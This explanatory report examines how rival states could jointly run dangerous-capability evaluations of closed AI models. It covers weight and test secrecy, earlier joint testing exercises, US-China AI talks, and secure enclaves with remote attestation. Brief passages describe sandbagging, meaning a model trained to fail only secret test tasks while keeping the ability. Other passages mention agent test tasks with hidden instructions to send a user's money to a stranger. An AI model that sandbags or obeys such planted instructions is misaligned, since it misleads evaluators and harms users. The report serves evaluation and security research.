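# Joint safety evaluation of frontier AI models between rival states when weights and test sets cannot cross borders

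## What a joint evaluation has to keep secret, and from whom

In a joint safety evaluation, two parties test an AI model together because one holds the model and the other holds the test. When the parties belong to rival states, each has good reason to keep its part secret from the other. Engineers have proposed locked-down hardware that can run the test on the model without revealing either party's part to the other, and have used it in small trials. Whether this could work between rivals depends on what each side is hiding and what it would have to believe about the other.

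A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model works well. Anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these "open" models and test them at home. The problem of joint evaluation arises with closed models, whose owners let outsiders send in text and read the replies but keep the weights on their own servers.

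A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone attempting serious harm. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, gives the examples of developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automating cyberattacks. The evaluator prepares a test set of prompts, tasks and scoring rules. It usually wants to know the most the model can do with its safeguards off, because a thief or a persistent user may get past them.

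In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in state A has finished a closed model but not yet released it. A government institute in state B has 200 secret hacking and biology tasks, and B's government wants to know how many the model can solve. A's government is willing to let B find out, perhaps because it wants to test B's models the same way next year.

### Why the laboratory guards its weights

The most obvious reason to keep a model's weights secret is financial. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the leading commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure is dated, but a thief who copies the weights still gets the model without paying to train it.

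Misuse matters at least as much to a government. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away or start from a model that never had them. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose maker claimed to have further trained an openly available model on material about malware. An owner also cannot recall a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

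An owner can also lose much of a model's value without losing the file. A competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers, a practice called distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, and that China called the accusation "groundless". Whoever is right, an American laboratory that opened a channel to a Chinese evaluator would have the dispute in mind. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its internal structure, so an owner may want to limit access to those too.

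### Why the institute guards its tests

A test loses its value once the model has trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had trained on leaked benchmark questions. It also cites later work in which such leaks inflated scores, and more so in larger models.

Those findings concern ordinary benchmarks, where a developer wants to score high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the laboratory would usually prefer a low score. If it had seen the 200 tasks, it could train the model to fail only those while keeping the underlying ability, a form of sandbagging (performing below true ability on a test). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into AI chips, gives this as a main reason to hide an evaluation's content from the developer.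 A leak could therefore raise B's result by accident or let the laboratory lower it deliberately, and B would not know which had happened.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as steering position and speed, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. They note that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

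Some tests are also dangerous in themselves. To score answers about a pathogen or a network intrusion, the institute needs an answer key, which may be hazardous or classified. A could also learn from the choice of questions which steps B's experts think are hard.

### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let Pₘ be what the model owner wants to keep private and Rₘ what it needs from the evaluator, and let Pₑ and Rₑ be the same for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty), or when the owner needs something the evaluator wants to keep private (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual.

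In the invented case, Pₘ contains the weights and Pₑ contains the 200 tasks. Rₑ contains the use of the model and some proof that it is the right version. Rₘ, less obviously, contains assurance that B is staying within the agreed bounds and not quietly extracting the model. The laboratory does not need the tasks themselves, but the easiest way to get this assurance is to read B's prompts. Similarly, B can test the model's behaviour without holding the weights. Much of the overlap therefore comes from using the easiest way to check on the other side. Each side could give up much less if there were another way to check, which secure hardware is meant to provide.

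The paper argues more broadly that external evaluation cannot be reliable until both parties have such protection, and that current practice protects the owner but neglects the evaluator. Evaluators depend on voluntary agreements, so an owner who dislikes the terms can withdraw.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss two objections to secret tests. The first is that the public can't scrutinize them, so a bad test may go unnoticed. To address this, the paper suggests that an outside body could accredit evaluators. The second is that an owner who knows the test can help to improve it. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that deeper access to the model would recover many of those benefits, and that independence may be worth losing the rest. Between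 rivals, that answer seems right but has a serious drawback. B could hardly trust A's advice on how to bring out the model's worst abilities, and without any advice it may miss some of them.

### Five ways to run the 200 tasks

| Arrangement | What crosses the border, and in what form | Who must trust whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B queries the model remotely | Prompts go to A, which can read them; answers come back | B trusts A to forget the prompts and to answer with the right model; A trusts B not to harvest the answers |
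| A ships the weights | A complete, usable model goes to B | A trusts B with the model for good; B trusts A to have sent the right one |
| B ships the tests | Tasks and scoring rules go to A in readable form; scores come back | B trusts A with the tests, the run and the report |
| Both send encrypted copies to a shared machine | Weights, tests or both travel as scrambled data, depending on where the machine stands; scores come out | Both trust the chip makers, the software inside and the protection against whoever holds the machine |
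| Each tests its own models at home | Scores, perhaps with a description of the method | Each trusts the other for everything behind the number |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes remote querying, which it calls black-box access, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but A's servers have to decrypt each prompt before the model can answer it. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether such promises cover external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify them. ARC-AGI's makers were wary enough to test OpenAI's o3 model on only a "semi-private" set of their abstract puzzles and to hold back the fully private one. An institute with biological weapons tasks has more to lose. A risks less, because distilling its model takes large-scale querying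 and the answers to 200 tasks would help little, though repeated runs that included word probabilities would reveal more.

If A sends its weights to B, B can keep its test set secret, but A's weights are fully exposed. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the nonprofit OpenMined, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. If laboratories will not do this for evaluators in friendly countries, they seem unlikely to do it for a rival government.

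Shipping the tests is worse for B than remote querying, because the scoring rules go with the prompts. B could instead send its own staff to A's premises with the tasks in a locked case, but they would still have to enter the tasks into a computer, and whoever controls it could read them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the most secure format but unfeasible for now, since states may see foreign evaluators as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear espionage.

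Testing at home puts neither secret at risk, and it comes closest to what the two leading AI powers have discussed in public. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods may well improve both sides' tests, but B's 200 tasks are never run on A's model, and B learns only what A chooses to tell it.

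The remaining option is a shared machine. In the simplest version, which needs no special hardware, a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it may know. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility but expect it to be politically difficult even between a company and an auditor. Two rival states would have to find someone they both trust with a frontier model and a classified test set.

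A secure enclave is meant to replace that person with a chip. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the host, whoever physically holds the machine, is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can also sign a report of the software it is running, which a distant party can check before sending anything. This is called remote attestation. Trask and colleagues combine the protected memory with remote attestation in what they call a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the model's owner never sees the tests. Cooperating organisations ran small versions of it in trials in 2024 and 2026.

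This arrangement still requires trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds unless the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip collude. That assumption is comfortable for two firms renting a machine from a commercial cloud, but much less so for rival states. The 2026 trial ran on Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's cloud, so a Chinese institute in B's position would have been relying on three American companies.

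Even with an enclave, weights or tests still have to cross a border. If the machine is in B, A's weights travel to B; if it is in A, B's tests travel to A; if it is in a third country, both travel. The enclave reduces how much the crossing reveals, because a host that receives encrypted data without the key cannot run it. This is a real advantage over the other ways of bringing B's tasks and A's model together. But the file is now held by a foreign state with every reason to look for the key, and a law that forbids the export may still apply even though the data is unreadable.

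### Six conditions

For the score to mean something to both governments, six things have to hold at once.

1. **The weights stay secret.** B comes away with scores and no usable part of the model, and the outputs it receives must not add up to a copy either.
2. **The tests stay secret.** This covers the model's answers as well as the tasks, because an answer often gives away the question. It also has to outlast the run, or B can use its 200 tasks only once.
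3. **Both sides know what code ran.** A program that quietly sent the tasks to an outside address would defeat the best chip. The difficulty is that the code may itself hold trade secrets. Trask and colleagues note that each party may then have to approve software it cannot fully read.
4. **The model tested is the one that matters.** An owner could submit one version and deploy another. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list a check against such switching among the features that future systems could include. A digital fingerprint can show that the file in the machine is the file A submitted. It cannot show that A has no stronger model in the next room.
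5. **Neither side can secretly open the hardware.** The host has the machine in its hands and, if it is a state, laboratories and time. Tlaie and Farrell put state espionage, and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, at the top of their scale of attacker capacity.
6. **Both legal systems allow it.** Export rules may cover the weights and secrecy laws the tests, and officials on each side would have to approve the crossing even in encrypted form.

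## What governments have tested together so far

Several governments on friendly terms have tested AI models together, mostly using models and tests that nobody needed to keep secret. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI, ran the joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, mainly to learn how to test together. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

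### Three exercises among friendly governments

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but it was more interested in whether three teams would get the same result.

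At first they did not.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

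On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each team's program extracted the final answer from the model's reply and how long a reply it allowed. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

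The differences on SQuAD 2.0 were deliberate. The American team spent extra time refining its prompts and scored more than nine F1 points above the British team with the same model. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer the model gave. The result shows how much elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do, can matter even on an easy public test.

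Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered conversational tasks in many languages, and one language model judged the replies.

The third exercise moved on to agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out their plans. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as the nine participants. Singapore led the half of the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the half on hacking.

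In Singapore's half, a task might tell the agent to find a fake passport, or to read an ordinary file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it avoided the harm. The tools were simulated, so a failing agent could not hurt anyone. The counts that Seah and colleagues give for each dataset add up to 158 tasks in English. Translating them into eight other languages brought the total to roughly 1,500.

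The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the agents' pass rate in English at about 40%. In its best language, the larger, closed model passed about 57% of the time and the smaller, open one about 35%. Pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier conversational tests, but the models and topics also changed, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

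Two other language models also judged the results and disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. The humans could see the models' verdicts while marking, so independent markers might have disagreed with the models even more often.

In the hacking half of the exercise, teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. All the teams started with ten attempts at each task, the same degree of randomness, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then changed different settings to see which affected the results. More randomness made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warns that a stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens.

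The transcripts also showed that the models had run into bugs in their virtual machine on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could have worked around the bugs, but the scores may still understate these models' capabilities.

### How the exercises avoided the secrecy problem

In the first exercise, both the model and the questions were public, so the weights and tests needed no protection. The teams still had to be careful about which model they were testing. According to the network, small differences, such as the model's exact version and how much its weights were compressed to save memory, can change a score.

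The third exercise included closed models only in the half on fraud and leaks. Unless the owners made a special arrangement, the testers would have used these models remotely, so the owners' servers would have received every prompt. That hardly mattered, because nearly all the tasks came from seven published datasets, and Kenya had written only ten new ones. The hacking half came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the teams used only open models there. The exercise therefore never used a secret test to evaluate a closed model for a dangerous capability.

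The members could tolerate the risk that a model had already trained on the public tests because they wanted to compare methods more than models. Institute B could not accept that risk in the invented example with 200 secret tasks.

Because the exercises were open, members could also find their mistakes. Singapore's first GSM8K score was wrong by more than six points, and the three teams found out why by reading one another's code and transcripts. If A and B disagreed about a score, doing the same would reveal the secret tasks to A and the inner workings of A's test system to B, so they would have to settle far more before the run. The network's suggestions include clarifying methods in advance and registering an experiment's plan before running it, and rivals would need to do both.

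Allies have gone a little further with closed models. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). This is closer to what A and B want, but the two countries are close allies and the model belonged to a company in one of them.

The United States helped lead the network's first exercise but is not on the published participant lists for the third. China is not listed for either exercise and was not a founding member of the network in 2024, although Mandarin was one of the nine languages in the third exercise. Singapore, which led half of that exercise, also took part in the 2026 double-blind trial. The network has gained practical experience that rival states could use, but its exercises have not involved rivals testing together.

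### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. That November, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI.

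Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". A few days later, in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November.

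They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already working. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

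The first public mention of testing came on November 10, in the speech where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against overestimating how much the two had in common. The Straits Times reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

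Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to China's official news agency in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump named "super intelligence" as one area for more cooperation. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

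Neither account mentions testing models or makes clear whether the dialogue met in November. In a November 24 column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Such rules could also affect where two rivals put a shared machine.

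Even if the exchange Bessent described takes place, it will fall well short of a joint evaluation, because he spoke only of sharing practices. An American official could explain how many attempts to give a model, or how to check whether a bug caused a failure, without revealing any secret test questions. Either government can already run secret tests on the other country's open models, but testing closed models requires permission, which sharing practices would not provide.

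### The case against cooperating on evaluations

Some people distrust any cooperation with a rival on AI, including on safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues take the worry seriously and describe four ways in which such work could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because the same research often makes a system both safer and more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
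- It could expose other national secrets. To estimate the damage an AI model could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assess these risks in four kinds of joint work: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

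One argument for verification is that it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. One state might declare how much computing power it used to train a model, and the other might check only that figure. The Open Skies Treaty is a comparable arrangement, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The sensors can confirm certain facts but are too coarse to reveal others. Verification still has risks, since an inspector in a data centre may learn about its security, and a partner could plant a flaw in a jointly developed tool.

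An evaluation is meant to find out something new, which makes it harder to limit what each side learns. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues see little direct danger of advancing AI worldwide, because measuring a model does not in itself improve it. They are more concerned about helping the rival, and elicitation is the most sensitive part of an evaluation.

Their example is the instruction to "think step by step". Testers can use it to measure a model's best performance, but developers can also use it to improve their products, and some have since built it into their systems. The network's SQuAD 2.0 results show the same overlap. The American institute's prompts produced much better performance than the British ones, and the members could share that lesson because they were glad to help one another. If the American team had found a comparable trick for hacking tasks, explaining it to a rival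 would have given that rival a better hacking tool.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and they made a Soviet weapon safer without making it more powerful. The safety benefit of a good elicitation technique can't be separated as neatly from what the technique reveals and the capability it adds.

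The scoring method can be risky to share too, because a good test helps anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous capability measure their progress. The questions can expose expert knowledge, as they could in B's case. Joint testing may also require each side to give the other access to its test systems or models, which a hostile partner could tamper with.

This is a strong argument against two rivals opening their test laboratories to each other, but a weaker one against joint evaluations in general. Much of what people know about elicitation is already public, including the step-by-step trick, so a rival with capable laboratories would gain mainly from unpublished techniques. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues also chose to compare only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. A government that fears its rival's next model may reasonably accept more risk to learn what that model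 can do than to agree on a set of definitions. Bucknall and colleagues say that their ranking is no reason to avoid working together on evaluations.

The paper's ranking also depends on how the two sides run the test. The paper notes that early trials suggest a secure environment can keep test data private. If A never saw B's prompts, it could not copy B's elicitation techniques from them, and the test would reveal much less. The danger of tampering would remain, and might grow, because each side would be putting its secrets on a machine that the other had reason to attack.

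### What rivals could share anyway

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think rivals could work together on several parts of evaluation without revealing much. They could study how to make tests more reliable, for example by dealing with models that have already seen the questions. They could examine whether models produce false or biased content, which reveals little about national defence. They could also share general test software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which the network used in its first exercise. Or they could compare ways of testing the systems that monitor AI models.

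A shared definition of an "AI incident" would be another modest start. One proposal is that the standard should also specify what information to report and to whom. The United States and China seem to need such a standard for their new alert channel, and they could write it without revealing test questions or model code.

The network's hacking exercise suggests that governments can test even sensitive subjects together. Three teams could openly compare how well agents broke into computer systems because the tasks and models were already public. American and Chinese institutes could in principle run a similar exercise if they kept any unpublished elicitation techniques to themselves.

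B could not learn from any of this whether A's unreleased model can solve B's 200 tasks. To find out, the two states have to put A's weights and B's tasks on a computer that both trust.

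## How secure enclaves and remote attestation work

A cloud company can normally see everything its customers do on its computers. It uses a control program called a hypervisor to split each physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can read and change the memory of all of them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, note that companies restrain their staff with background checks and access audits, which do not remove the company's ability to read or change that memory.

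A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where software can run without exposing its data to the host. The host supplies the electricity, memory and network connection, but it should see only encrypted data. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Two newer designs, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside.

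### Keys and encrypted memory

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

In AMD's chain of certificates, a root key that AMD keeps to itself signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's key, according to *SoK*, a survey of enclaves in commercial clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025). The chip's key also depends on the version of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), so a chip with old firmware can't sign as if it were up to date. A cloud company can instead use a key that AMD derives for that company. This makes it easier to move work between computers, but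 the signature then identifies the company and not the chip. Two rivals who had agreed on one particular machine would therefore want the chip's own key.

Intel has more direct influence over who can use its system. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the owner of a server with several processors must register it with Intel, which checks the processors and their firmware before issuing a certificate. Without that certificate, a remote party has no reason to trust the server's signatures.

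When a protected virtual machine starts, the chip generates a random key to encrypt the machine's memory. On AMD's chips, a small security processor creates the key and sends it directly to the memory controller, the part that moves data between the processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. No software on the host can read the key, and the chip destroys it when the virtual machine stops. The data is unencrypted inside the processor because the processor has to compute with it.

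Encryption alone would not stop the host from swapping blocks of encrypted memory or restoring old ones. AMD's chips check memory accesses against a table designed to catch such tampering. Intel's chips flag any protected memory that an outsider has altered, and shut the virtual machine down when it next tries to read that memory.

Neither company promises that the machine will keep running, since whoever controls the host can turn it off. If state A hosted the evaluation, it could stop a run that seemed to be going badly. Institute B would know the run had stopped but wouldn't have a score.

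### Extending the protection to the graphics processor

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The weights and tasks have to be readable in that memory too, and they reach it over a connection that the host can tap.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 GPU works with a protected virtual machine in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Nvidia burns an identity key into each GPU, much as Intel and AMD do with their processors. At start-up, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive temporary keys from it. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in ordinary memory that the host can access. The GPU collects the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Results come back the same way.

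The GPU also blocks the host from reading that protected region and most of its control registers, the small storage slots that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues scanned the registers to test this. With protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those 1,042 matter.

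*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. A terabyte of weights would need at least 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the traffic between them would have to take a slower, encrypted route through the host. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both its memory and NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. A remote user checks signed reports from the processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its temporary keys only after the checks succeed.

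### How B checks a machine it cannot see

B still has to tell a real enclave from an ordinary server that imitates one. It uses remote attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system, for example, and the operating system hashes the application. Intel's chips store the results in special registers. One covers the virtual machine's firmware, and others cover its settings, operating system and applications. Software can't simply overwrite the later registers. It can only extend them, using a hash function called SHA-384:

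new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new hash)

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Because each calculation includes the old value, the final value depends on every item loaded and the order of loading. A malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of how it was loaded.

*Intel TDX Demystified* sets out the check itself, which in B's case would go like this:

1. B sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
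2. The protected virtual machine asks the chip for a report that contains the nonce and the register values.
3. A small Intel-written enclave on the same computer confirms that the report came from that computer, and signs it.
4. B follows the certificates from that signature back to Intel, and checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of them.
5. B looks for its nonce. If it is missing, someone may be replaying an old report from a time when the machine ran honest software.
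6. B checks that the firmware is up to date and compares the hashes with the values it expects. Only if everything matches does it send its tasks.

A dishonest host could still forward B's request to an honest enclave elsewhere and pass off that enclave's report as its own. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and has the chip include the public key, or a hash of it, in the signed report. B encrypts its tasks so that reading them requires the matching private key, which the dishonest host doesn't have.

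The GPU needs a similar check, which depends heavily on Nvidia because the company makes the chip, vouches for it, and supplies the values that a healthy one should report. Software inside the protected virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root and checks with an Nvidia service whether any has been revoked. It then downloads the expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them with the GPU's report.

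A can use the same checks to protect its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how an owner can encrypt the weights, copy them to the machine in advance, and keep the decryption key on a separate server. The server releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The white paper warns against letting the cloud company run that server, because the company could then decrypt the weights itself. It also notes that a thief can store the encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

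### Why someone must be able to rebuild the software

A hash identifies a piece of software without showing what the software does. If the operating system contains a hidden backdoor, the chip will still correctly sign that system's hash. B therefore needs to know which source code each hash corresponds to.

Reading the source code isn't enough, because the program on the machine may have come from a slightly different version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the assurance fails if either party controls the build, the process that turns source code into a working program. If A builds the program, B can't rule out an extra line that copies B's tasks.

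A reproducible build solves this because it always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. If A built the program, B rebuilt it at home, and the two hashes matched, B would know that the version on the machine came from the code it had read. B could also rely on other people to rebuild it. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

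Reproducible builds take work because everyone has to use identical tools, libraries and build scripts. As alternatives, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention analysing the finished program to see whether it matches its source, or using a ready-made program that outsiders have already checked. Developers also often have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign the result. Between rivals, that would mean B has to trust another company.

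Even a correct hash is useful only if it covers everything that matters, because someone who can change a setting it doesn't cover may be able to change what the program does while the hash stays the same. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurement was an important source of weaknesses. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose operating system still allows remote login, where an administrator could log in and alter the code after the chip has signed the report. The software inside an enclave therefore has to run without remote login, a keyboard or a screen.

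Commercial clouds have often fallen short of this. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure service placed a closed-source Microsoft layer between the customer's operating system and the chip, so customers couldn't reproduce the layer's hash. Azure also requested the chip's report once, at start-up, and stored it, so customers couldn't insert a nonce. Amazon used open-source firmware that customers could rebuild, but the hash covered only the firmware and not the operating system. In both cases the customer had to trust the cloud company, which an enclave should make unnecessary. The 2026 double-blind trial, on Google's cloud, had a similar weakness because outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of its operating system.

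### The layers that stay closed

Even in a well-designed system, the processor's lowest-level code and the firmware of its security parts stay closed, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since the same manufacturer already signs the attestation. They add that this code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one of them.

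Remote attestation protects well against a dishonest cloud company. It is less reassuring if B fears the manufacturer's own government, because the manufacturer writes the firmware and holds the keys used to certify it.

The GPU is even harder to inspect. Nvidia has published some of its drivers, but most of the code that implements the GPU's protection is closed. Gu and colleagues tested six routes by which data moves between the processor and the GPU. They couldn't determine whether one route was secure because it runs through closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs.

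All these layers, open and closed, belong to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Removing unneeded programs makes this base smaller and easier to check, but a flaw in any remaining layer could expose the weights or the tasks.

### Why two users are harder to protect than one

Engineers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that runs the computer. A single customer chooses the software and has no reason to attack itself. When A and B share an enclave, A could supply a program that leaks B's tasks, and every hardware check would still succeed.

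The basic remedy is for both sides to read and agree to the program, then check its hash before sending anything. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the hash and then enter their balances. Cryptographic methods can do the same without special hardware, but running a large model this way is far slower.

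An AI evaluation needs much more code than that, and some of it may be secret. Neither side wants to show the other its code. A's inference code, which uses the weights to produce answers, can reveal how the model is built. B's scoring code can reveal what its experts look for in an answer.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping secrets out of the code. The enclave runs a general-purpose program that everyone can inspect, and the model's weights and design arrive as encrypted data. A well-designed program could run many different models, but it would suit A less well if some of A's secrets were in unusual code that the program didn't support.

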